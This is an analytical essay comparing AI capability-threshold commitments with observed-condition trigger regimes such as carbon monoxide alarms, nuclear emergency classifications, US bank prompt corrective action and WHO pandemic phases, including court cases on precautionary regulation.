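# Why existing trigger regimes watch observed hazards rather than anticipated capabilities

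## What a trigger watches, and the argument to be tested

A trigger regime is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a set response once a measured value crosses a line. Nuclear regulators apply such rules to the state of a reactor, bank supervisors to a bank's capital, and health agencies to case counts. Since late 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published similar rules that require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Every trigger regime has four parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold (the value or description at which the response is required), the response, and a decision-maker.

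The household carbon monoxide alarm has all four. Carbon monoxide is a poisonous, invisible and odourless gas produced when fuel burns incompletely. The quantity is its concentration in the air, in parts per million (ppm), and how long that concentration lasts. The thresholds are 70 ppm for an hour, 150 ppm for ten minutes and 400 ppm for four minutes, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the American alarm standard UL 2034. The response is to leave the house at once and call the emergency services. Decision-making is divided between committees of regulators, university researchers, manufacturers and fire officers, who choose the thresholds, and a sensor, which applies them without human judgement.

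Those numbers rest on a long record of poisonings. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet* reports that carbon monoxide from consumer products other than cars kills more than 200 Americans a year. According to the fact sheet, most people feel nothing up to about 70 ppm. Higher concentrations cause headache, fatigue and nausea, and at a sustained 150 to 200 ppm people can become disoriented, pass out and die. According to UL (2005), work on the standard began in 1989, and the first edition, in 1992, drew on information from the gas appliance industry, emergency responders and doctors. Later revisions addressed the alarms' performance. From October 1998, for instance, an alarm had to stay silent through thirty days at 30 ppm.

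### Hazard, harm and risk

The argument below depends on distinguishing harm, hazard and risk, which are often used as synonyms. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", whether or not it has hurt anyone. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In the house, the gas is the hazard and the family's poisoning would be the harm. The risk depends on things like whether the family is asleep.

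Suppose the gas in the hallway has reached 150 ppm and everyone still feels well. An instrument can detect the hazard, but no harm has happened yet. Manufacturers design alarms to sound at this stage, before the gas reaches life-threatening levels. So a trigger that watches an observed hazard can be entirely preventive, because the hazard can be observed before it causes harm.

Observed-condition and anticipatory triggers differ in how we know that the measured value leads to harm. An observed-condition trigger fires on the measured state of a hazard already present, and past cases have established the link between that state and harm. An anticipatory trigger relies on a link inferred from theory or a scenario, because no such harm has yet occurred. Suppose nobody had ever died of carbon monoxide, but a toxicologist argued from the chemistry of blood that 150 ppm should be deadly. An alarm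 set on that advice would be anticipatory, even if it used the same sensor and siren as today's alarms.

### What an AI threshold watches

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an if-then commitment as a promise or rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the model's release or development must be delayed if they are not ready. In his example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it. (Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned.) The "if" half is a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do that would require stronger safeguards. An earlier Anthropic definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety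 Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, adds that reaching the threshold signals a meaningful rise in risk if the existing safeguards do not change.

Triggers for AI models have the same four parts. The quantity is what the model can do, as shown by a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model has, or is near, a capability of concern. The response is a set of safeguards, such as closer monitoring of users or tighter security around the model's files. The decision-maker has mostly been the company that built the model. The threshold is usually a description in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that one of Anthropic's thresholds, on AI research, had a fairly precise number. It adds that the company gave no method for measuring that number and that its other thresholds had none.

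AI triggers measure something real. An evaluation tests an actual model, and when the threshold fires, the model already has the capability. Some thresholds also depend on how AI is used. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Staff could establish much of that by observing their own workplace. But nobody has observed the next step, in which such a system sabotages its surroundings and makes a global catastrophe more likely.

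A threat model fills the gap with a step-by-step account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and what now stands in the way. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers use threat models of misuse to find the capability levels that should trigger safeguards, and only then design the tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) says that whoever sets a threshold should be able to justify why a model at that level makes the threat more likely to occur. Carbon monoxide is already known to be poisonous, but a model that passes the test is a hazard under the ISO/IEC definition only if the threat model is right.

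People generally write these thresholds before any model has reached them, which adds a second layer of anticipation. Karnofsky describes the exercise as preparing for risks from models "that do not exist yet" and calls it inherently difficult.

### The form and the content

People tend to conflate the question of whether the if-then form was borrowed from older fields with the question of whether its anticipatory content was, but the evidence supports different answers to the two.

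There is little to dispute about the form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "ubiquitous across nearly every policy domain and jurisdiction". Anthropic said it had modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded standards for handling dangerous biological materials. The form also suits ordinary emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) matches the companies' policies to prevention and monitoring, the first two of the four phases in China's emergency response system, and finds that the core structure fits.

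The same paper shows that having a place for thresholds in an emergency plan does not determine what those thresholds should be. China's planners already had the phases and a list of emergencies that included AI security incidents, and official guidance already acknowledged both AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. Yet Zhang and colleagues still recommend adding tests and thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, because existing Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

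Power stations have worked this way for decades, so the form is not new, but that doesn't show whether the content is. Nor does the fact that hardly anyone discussed if-then commitments for AI before late 2023, since old ideas can be given a new name. The argument that follows is about content.

### The argument

1. Most established trigger regimes fire on a measured condition of a hazard that already exists.
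2. AI capability thresholds fire on a property whose link to harm comes from a threat model of events that have not occurred.
3. Writing such a threshold therefore needs something that the precedents do not supply.
4. Regulators alone would not have supplied it, or would have done so much later.

Conclusion: safety researchers, meaning people who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm, made a difference to the anticipatory element of AI rules.

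**Premise 1** is a claim about most regimes, so one counterexample would not refute it. A survey of established regimes could, if it found many whose thresholds rest on harms nobody has seen. Thresholds based on estimated risks look like a promising place to search. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers have to estimate that figure because they cannot measure it directly. But aircraft have crashed, so the link between such failures and deaths is a matter of record. This makes the case awkward for the words "measured condition" but much less awkward for the idea behind them.

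**Premise 2** would fail if the people who set AI thresholds had worked from incidents in which models with the relevant capability caused the relevant harm. Deciding how narrowly to define that harm is difficult. Under a broad definition, there are past cases, because terrorists have tried to use chemical and biological weapons and criminals break into computers every day. But the property being measured is a model's capability, so the fair test is whether there are cases in which that capability led to the harm.

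Cyberattacks put the most pressure on this premise. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to turn the companies' wording into numbers. For each type of attack they multiply the expected number of attempts in a year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h). The contribution of AI is the difference between two such products:

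added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Experience can inform the second product, which Anterola and colleagues anchor to an estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. There is less evidence for the first product. Tests on a simulated corporate network give some indication of what models can do, but Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes and success probabilities as illustrative assumptions. When they apply the same structure to biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to support any number. The premise therefore seems to hold for biology but only partly for cyber, where the baseline is observed and the increment is still mostly inferred.

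That may change, because an anticipatory trigger can become an observed-condition trigger as cases accumulate. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, Fried (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI had for the first time rated a model, Astra, as reaching its "Critical" cyber threshold, at a time of increasing AI-fuelled attacks. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had presented preliminary evidence about Astra alongside a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Anyone who rewrites the cyber threshold can now draw on actual events. But the wording that Astra met dates from April 2025, so it cannot have been based on incidents in the summer of 2026. Premise 2 has to be read as a claim about what a threshold's writers knew when they wrote it.

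One of the two ways to attack **premise 3** is to show that a regulator can write a workable threshold without a threat model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* records that the AI-specific thresholds in existence by January 2025 relied mainly on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order set one at 10^26. Koessler and colleagues regard training computation as easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A computation threshold does not specify what that closer look is for, so it does not serve as a capability threshold.

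The other objection is that an older field already had the missing ingredient. This is partly right, so the premise should be narrowed. Koessler and colleagues describe risk models that trace pathways from risk factors to harm, and they note that US nuclear regulators use limits on acceptable risk to work out which safety measures are adequate. The general method of reasoning from a pathway to a safeguard was therefore already available. But no reactor rulebook covers which step defeats a would-be poisoner or how much a chatbot would help with it. Even the AI companies' own accounts of this are incomplete. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

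**Premise 4** is a claim about what would have happened without the researchers, and it is the hardest of the four to test. Strong evidence against it would be a government document that set out a capability threshold, with its own threat model, before the researchers' work or independently of it. Evidence of influence is easier to find but proves less. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, but legislators who built on those frameworks might have written their own if none had existed. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to say how much risk is acceptable, but this does not help test the premise, because it is compatible with regulators never having done so.

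"Much later" also needs a length, or no finding could count against the claim. A sensible reading is "after a model with the capability had arrived". About seventeen months passed between the publication of the cyber wording that Astra met and the arrival of the first model to meet it. A regulator that began work in April 2025 would have been in time if it took one year, but too late if it took two.

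Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because it also requires that safety researchers supplied the threat models. Karnofsky himself gives the job of proposing and refining dangerous capabilities to specialists in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. If such specialists wrote the decisive parts of those models, they deserve much of the credit for the anticipatory element.

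## Triggers that fire on measured conditions: reactors, banks and epidemics

The American rules for nuclear emergencies and failing banks and the international rules for pandemics are detailed and well documented, and all three have been tested by real events, though three regimes are too few to prove premise 1. For each, this section covers what officials measure, where the thresholds are, what must happen when one is crossed, and whether the trigger fired early enough to help.

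### Reactors

An American nuclear plant needs an emergency plan to get an operating licence, and the plan must include a scheme for classifying emergencies. The four classes, from mildest to most severe, are notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. *Emergency classifications*, a glossary entry by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines them as "sets of plant conditions" that indicate levels of risk to the public.

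A plant enters one of these classes when it reaches an emergency action level. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines such a level as a "predetermined, site-specific, observable threshold" for a plant condition. Federal regulations require these levels to be based on conditions and instruments inside the plant and on monitoring on and off the site.

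*Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, a template from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, sets out the detailed thresholds, and each plant fills in its own numbers. The NRC endorsed the seventh revision in September 2025. Most of the thresholds are instrument readings, such as temperatures, water levels, pressures and radiation levels. Others are events, such as an earthquake or an armed attack. The person in charge may also declare an emergency on judgement alone.

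The core of the scheme is a table of three barriers that stand between the radioactive material in the fuel and the public. They are the metal cladding around the fuel, the coolant system (the reactor vessel and the pipes through which its water circulates) and the containment building. For each barrier the template lists the readings that count as a potential loss and those that count as a loss. The class then follows from a count:

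- **Alert:** a loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system.
- **Site area emergency:** a loss or potential loss of any two barriers.
- **General emergency:** a loss of any two barriers, plus a loss or potential loss of the third.

Trouble with the containment alone does not produce an alert, because the scheme gives more weight to the two inner barriers.

Suppose a pipe cracks inside the containment of a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid, and the operators cannot isolate the leak. The temperatures below are examples from the template, and a plant may substitute others.

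| What the operators observe | What it counts as | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The leak is big enough to require emergency cooling | Coolant system: potential loss | Alert |
| The leak outruns the pumps, and the coolant is no longer safely below its boiling point | Coolant system: loss | Alert |
| Sensors at the top of the core read above 700 °F (371 °C) | Cladding: potential loss | Site area emergency |
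| The same sensors read above 1,200 °F (649 °C) | Cladding: loss | Site area emergency |
| The procedure for restoring core cooling has not worked after 15 minutes | Containment: potential loss | General emergency |

The template deliberately requires a general emergency once a large amount of radioactive material is loose inside the containment building with enough energy to drive it out, even if the building is still intact and the public has received no radiation. The Nuclear Energy Institute notes that the barrier count can require a general emergency when calculated doses outside the plant would support only a site area emergency.

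Separate thresholds cover radiation that escapes. They are 10 millirem for an alert, 100 for a site area emergency and 1,000 for a general emergency, at or beyond a chosen point near the site boundary. (An average American receives roughly 600 millirem a year from natural and medical sources.) The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 7 Change Summary* (2024) explains the scale by reference to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide for protecting the public early in an accident, which starts at 1,000 millirem. An alert therefore fires at 1 percent of the dose at which officials would consider moving people.

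Each class requires a different response. An unusual event readies the operations staff. An alert activates the plant's whole emergency organisation. In a site area emergency, the plant staffs its response centres and sends out monitoring teams, and the people who would run a nearby evacuation go to their posts. A general emergency starts measures that the authorities chose in advance to protect the public. Operators have 15 minutes to assess a condition, and the plant must be able to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency.

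It is hard to judge whether the upper classes fire in time, because plants rarely reach them. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists (an advocacy group that monitors the industry), reports that American plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious. One of the few higher declarations came in March 1990, when a truck knocked out the outside power supply at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the backup generator did not keep running. The plant declared a site area emergency, operators restored power after 36 minutes, and no radiation escaped. The only general emergency at an American plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, came before the present scheme existed, so the general emergency class in the bottom row of the table above has never had a real test in the United States.

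The industry has much more experience with events at the lower end of the scale, and has used it to revise the triggers. Revision 7 dropped a trigger for small radioactive releases and another for a tornado striking the site, because such events did not by themselves justify an emergency. It moved two others from alert down to unusual event. It also corrected a radiation threshold for some reactors. Monitors in the containment can pick up radiation from inside intact pipes, so operators must now confirm a high reading with a second sign that coolant is leaking. It also removed a trigger that depended on a water sample, because the sample could take hours to collect and analyse and operators have 15 minutes to decide whether to declare an emergency.

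Those revisions guard against false alarms. The Nuclear Energy Institute points out that overestimating a threat has risks too, because people can be harmed during an evacuation. Dozens of minor declarations a year give the people who write the thresholds evidence for correcting them.

Not every threshold came from experience. The template makes a total loss of alternating-current power for more than 15 minutes a site area emergency, partly because risk models had shown that long power losses contribute heavily to the chance of core damage. Later, in 2011, three reactors at Fukushima suffered core damage after losing power. Still, the operators observe an actual loss of power in a machine whose need for cooling nobody disputes.

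### Banks

In 1991, Congress created a trigger regime for American banks called prompt corrective action. It requires regulators to sort insured banks into five categories by capital, and to act more severely as capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at the values on its books and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach the federal fund that insures deposits, and the regime's main purpose is to protect that fund.

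Since January 2015 the categories have had these lines:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
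| Critically undercapitalised | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which a business loan counts in full, most home mortgages count for less and a US government bond counts for nothing. They differ in what counts as capital. Common equity tier 1 is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, while total capital also includes some long-term debt and loss reserves. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by average total assets, with no risk weighting. To qualify for either of the top two categories, a bank must meet every threshold in that category's row. The largest banks face an additional leverage test, and qualifying small banks may use a single leverage ratio instead of the full set.

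The duties become stricter as a bank's capital falls. An adequately capitalised bank needs permission to take brokered deposits, which intermediaries place in bulk and can quickly move elsewhere. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and it faces limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches. The regulator must take further action against a significantly undercapitalised bank, such as forcing it to sell shares or merge, capping the interest it pays or dismissing its managers. The bank also needs approval to give its senior executives bonuses or raises. Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

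A hypothetical bank has $1 billion of assets, or $750 million after risk weighting, and $80 million of capital, all of it common equity. Its bad loans carry a 100 percent risk weight, so each dollar it writes off reduces capital, assets and risk-weighted assets by a dollar each.

| Losses so far | Capital left | Total capital ratio | Tangible equity to assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $80m | 10.7% | 8.0% | Well capitalised |
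| $15m | $65m | 8.8% | 6.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| $25m | $55m | 7.6% | 5.6% | Undercapitalised |
| $40m | $40m | 5.6% | 4.2% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $62m | $18m | 2.6% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

This bank must submit a restoration plan once it loses 2.5 percent of its original assets, and a deadline for closing it starts to run once it loses 6.2 percent. At that point, its assets still exceed its debts by $18 million on its books. If the books are right and the regulator closes the bank promptly, the insurance fund should lose little or nothing.

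Capital triggers did not prevent losses to the insurance fund in the financial crisis. *Bank Regulation* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is the most thorough account of how they performed. The tier 1 thresholds were then 6, 4 and 3 percent, a little looser than today's. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest capital categories, and 270 of them failed. Every failure cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets.

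If the hypothetical bank had failed with a loss of that size, the fund would have been about $260 million short, even though the bank had $18 million to spare on its books. Part of such a gap comes from the expense of closing a bank and selling its assets quickly, but much of it must have come from loans worth far less than the banks had recorded.

The regime also often gave little warning before a bank failed. Nearly half of the banks that failed after falling into the low categories had been there for two quarters or less. Forty percent of the 270 skipped the undercapitalised stage and first triggered the regime at one of the two lowest levels. Another 25 banks failed without triggering it.

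GAO tested whether going through the process had reduced losses from bank failures. After adjusting for the banks' prior condition, it found losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence that the regime has no effect, because the comparison covers only banks that failed and leaves out any that raised capital early to stay above the thresholds. Officials at the deposit insurer told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for that reason. Regulators also valued the 90-day rule, which gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank and so led to higher bids.

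The underlying problem is that capital is a lagging indicator. It falls only after borrowers have missed payments and the bank has recorded the losses. Leading indicators, which move earlier, were available. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, bad loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that would later fail and 1 percent at comparable healthy ones. Of 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards, regulators had put more than four in five on a watch list within the two years before failure, with a median lead of 631 days.

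Regulators often knew about a bank's problems, but the law required them to act only when its capital fell too low. When action was optional, it often came late. Half of the 60 failed banks that GAO reviewed from January 2008 to June 2009 had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed.

In 1991, the year Congress passed the law, GAO had already found that capital typically lagged behind other signs of trouble in the cases it sampled. Twenty years later, GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, while acknowledging that more sensitive triggers would catch more failing banks but also force healthy ones to take expensive and unnecessary corrective action.

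Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies with about $209 billion of assets, failed in March 2023 without leaving the top category. It had put a large share of its customers' deposits into long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the market value of those bonds fell as rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they are repaid, so the fall did not reduce its capital. At the end of 2022 the parent company disclosed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on those bonds, against total equity of about $16 billion. The bank's common equity ratio was around 15 percent, more than twice the 6.5 percent that the top category requires.

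On March 8 the parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the morning after. Deposit insurance covers only up to $250,000, and more than nine-tenths of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

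The missing triggers that GAO had proposed might well not have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problems. Two of the indicators that predicted bank failures in 2008 to 2010 were a high share of bad loans and a low share of securities. Silicon Valley Bank had few bad loans and an exceptionally large stock of securities, so it would have looked safer than most banks on both measures. The earlier failures began with property loans, and a warning system fitted to them was poorly suited to detecting a problem with the price of government-backed bonds.

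Rising interest rates were a known hazard, having ruined many American savings institutions around 1980. Supervisors had also noticed signs of trouble. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review of the failure, published in April 2023. The data for a better trigger existed, and the parent company had itself published the most important figure, but the number that created a legal duty to act did not change.

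### Epidemics

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, had a six-step scale for influenza pandemics when a new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Phases 1 to 3 covered influenza viruses in animals, up to the point where they caused scattered human infections. The upper phases depended on how far a virus had spread among people:

- **Phase 4:** confirmed human-to-human transmission able to sustain outbreaks in a community.
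- **Phase 5:** sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region.
- **Phase 6:** the same, plus community outbreaks in at least one country in another region.

WHO divides the world into six regions, so a virus could reach the top of the scale through three countries.

On April 25 WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a public health emergency of international concern, the first under rules that had taken effect in 2007. WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 two days later. By then it considered containment impossible because the virus had spread too far. It did not declare phase 6 until June 11, when laboratories had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries.

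WHO stayed at phase 5 for six weeks, a long time given how simple the scale's criteria were. By the middle of May, Japan, which is in a different WHO region from Mexico and the United States, had reported clusters in schools around Kobe and Osaka. That month, governments including Britain's and Japan's urged WHO not to declare a pandemic on the basis of spread alone, since most patients were recovering without treatment. The criteria were clear, but a person still had to decide that the outbreak met them, and that person was under pressure to wait.

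A phase did not legally oblige governments to do anything. WHO's guidance recommended actions for each phase, and countries tied their own plans to the phases. Several European governments had signed advance contracts for large vaccine purchases that took effect when WHO declared phase 6, a declaration based on a judgement about where the virus was spreading.

The complaint about severity had merit. When Chan declared phase 6, she said she expected the pandemic to be moderate, but the scale did not measure severity. A virus that killed one patient in fifty would have reached phase 6 by the same criteria as one that killed one in several thousand. The public was also confused, because a page on WHO's website had for years described a pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths. A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician and health-policy scholar, reported in 2011 that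 WHO had lacked a consistent measure of severity and that its phases were needlessly complex. It found no evidence that drug companies had influenced the declaration.

Counting spread has some merit because a laboratory can confirm that a virus has reached a new country. To estimate how deadly the virus is, epidemiologists need to know how many people caught it and recovered at home, and nobody knows that in the first weeks. In the 2009 pandemic, an official who wanted a firm figure on severity would have had to wait until long after the pandemic ended. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a study led by Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2012 that the true number in the first year was between about 150,000 and 575,000.

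In 2013 WHO replaced the numbered phases with looser ones that are not tied to individual countries' actions. Its main legal triggers today are in the International Health Regulations, which member states amended in 2024. The United States rejected the amendments, which took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them.

Under the regulations, a government that learns of a worrying event has 48 hours to assess whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these criteria are met, the government has to notify WHO within 24 hours. Governments have to report a few diseases without applying the criteria, including smallpox and any human case of a new type of influenza. The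 director-general then consults a committee of experts and decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern.

The amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. To qualify, an event must be an international emergency caused by a communicable disease, and it must meet four conditions. It must have spread widely to and within several countries, exceed the capacity of their health systems, and cause substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk is enough to meet any of these three conditions. It must also call for faster and closer international coordination, with action across whole governments and societies.

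The definition therefore now includes severity, though through effects on hospitals and economies rather than a death rate. It is also less precise. Phase 6 required outbreaks in three countries, while "high risk" and "substantial" disruption have no numerical thresholds and leave more to the director-general's judgment. The words "high risk" also allow a declaration before the spread has happened, so the new trigger relies less on observed spread than the old phases did.

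### A known course

All of these triggers can fire before the final harm occurs. Operators can declare a general emergency while the containment is still intact, regulators close a bank whose books still show that it can repay its depositors, and WHO declared a pandemic when laboratories had confirmed fewer than 150 deaths. Each trigger fires partway through a process that people had already seen run to its end. Overheated fuel loses its cladding and releases radioactive material. Losses on bad loans use up a bank's capital and then the insurance fund's money. A virus that sustains outbreaks on two continents spreads to the others, as new strains of influenza did in 1918, 1957 and 1968.

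Epidemics fit this pattern least well. The pandemic influenza virus identified in April 2009 was new, and officials reasoned from related viruses. But they knew the course of earlier influenza pandemics, and they had patients to examine and a virus to sequence.

Earlier cases can justify a threshold, and they also let critics show that it is in the wrong place. GAO could judge that capital ratios were a late indicator because it had data on 295 failed banks to compare with the survivors, and it could use the same records to test bad loans as a replacement. The Fineberg committee could criticize the alert phases because a mild pandemic had just reached the highest one. Silicon Valley Bank shows that learning from earlier cases has limits.

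## Why regulators prefer measured conditions, and whether they are right

Regulators have four main reasons to tie a trigger to a condition they can measure. Past cases help them decide where to set the threshold. Courts expect agencies to support a rule with evidence. Legislatures tend to act after disasters, when there is something to measure. And a measured number makes it harder for an official to put off an unwelcome decision. These reasons explain much about the reactor, bank and epidemic rules, but each has exceptions that matter for AI.

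### Calibrating a threshold

A trigger can fail by firing when no harm was coming (a false alarm) or by not firing when harm was coming (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so whoever sets it has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided.

Suppose a regulator has records of 1,000 banks, 50 of which failed within two years, and wants a trigger based on the share of loans that have gone bad. A false alarm costs a healthy bank $2 million in needless restrictions, and a missed failure costs the insurance fund an extra $20 million because the regulator didn't step in early.

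| Trigger fires when bad loans exceed | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 5 | 190 | $480m |
| 3% | 35 | 15 | 57 | $414m |
| 5% | 20 | 30 | 10 | $620m |

The regulator should choose 3 percent. If a miss cost $100 million instead, the totals would be $880 million, $1,614 million and $3,020 million, and 2 percent would be the best of the three thresholds, even though four out of five alarms would be false.

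If none of the 1,000 banks had ever failed, every alarm in the records would count as false and no threshold would miss a failure, so the method would select a trigger that never fired. Without past failures, the method always leads to inaction, which is worse than a loss of precision. A regulator who suspects that banks could fail can guess the missing numbers, but the threshold then depends on the guess.

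Plenty of cases don't guarantee a good threshold either, since someone still has to check the trigger against them. In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan tested a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over about 38,000 hospital stays, the program missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. It also raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right.

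Regulators sometimes set a threshold at a level where they have no cases of harm. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene, an industrial solvent and ingredient of petrol, from 10 ppm in the air to 1 ppm. According to *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court case about the new limit, nobody disputed that benzene could damage the blood at 25 to 40 ppm, and studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia. OSHA said it had too little data at 10 ppm and below to draw a curve relating dose to harm.

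OSHA noted that a customary way around this problem is to divide the lowest observed harmful level by a safety factor of 10 to 100. Starting from 25 ppm, that gives a limit between 0.25 and 2.5 ppm. A regulator can therefore set a threshold well below the range of the data, provided that there is an observed harmful level to divide. Nobody has observed the level of AI capability at which a novice succeeds in building a biological weapon, so regulators cannot use this method to set a threshold for that capability.

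### Rules that have to survive in court

Companies can challenge an American agency's rule in court, where judges examine whether the agency's evidence and reasons support it. The benzene limit failed this test by five votes to four. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens held that OSHA first had to find that the existing 10 ppm limit left workers facing a "significant risk" of serious harm, and that the agency bore the burden of proof.

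OSHA's policy, by contrast, was to presume that a known carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. Whether 10 ppm had ever hurt anyone hardly mattered under this policy, and OSHA had not asked for public comments on the question. The only study that offered evidence of extra leukaemia at such levels, by the Dow Chemical Company, found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected by chance. But all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals too. An industry witness calculated that keeping the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA expected companies to spend about $266 million on equipment alone to meet the new one.

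Stevens worried that the policy would let OSHA impose enormous costs, with little benefit, for each of the thousands of workplace substances suspected of causing cancer. But he did not require the agency to wait for deaths. He wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes. OSHA could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

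Four years earlier, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had upheld a rule on weaker evidence, also by a single vote. Over five years, the rule cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon. Both sides agreed that lead is poisonous at high concentrations, that people can absorb it from the air, and that cars emitted about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell where lead in the blood came from. The manufacturers wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prove that exhaust alone had harmed people.

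Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected that demand. The Clean Air Act let EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and something can endanger people without harming them, as when a hurricane threatens a town but misses it. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a smaller chance of harm is enough when the harm would be worse. "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation," he wrote. EPA could rely on trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

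The two decisions differ largely because Congress had written different statutes. Even within the Clean Air Act, as Wright pointed out, the section on national air quality standards required EPA to find that a pollutant had an actual adverse effect before listing it. Congress can decide how much proof an agency needs, and it can write a threshold into a statute without compiling a record. An agency would now find it harder to interpret vague wording as permission to act on less proof. The appeals court gave "great deference" to EPA's interpretation of "will endanger", but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes.

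Ethyl was also an easier case than AI. Lead was a known poison, and EPA had to infer how much of the poisoning came from exhaust. Wright cited a decision that went further. A mining company had dumped asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The evidence that swallowing the fibres could cause cancer was inconclusive, but the judges held that an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" was enough to show danger. They still gave the company a reasonable time to stop. American law has therefore allowed regulation on an inferred link to harm, at least where the statute is precautionary and recognised experts make the inference.

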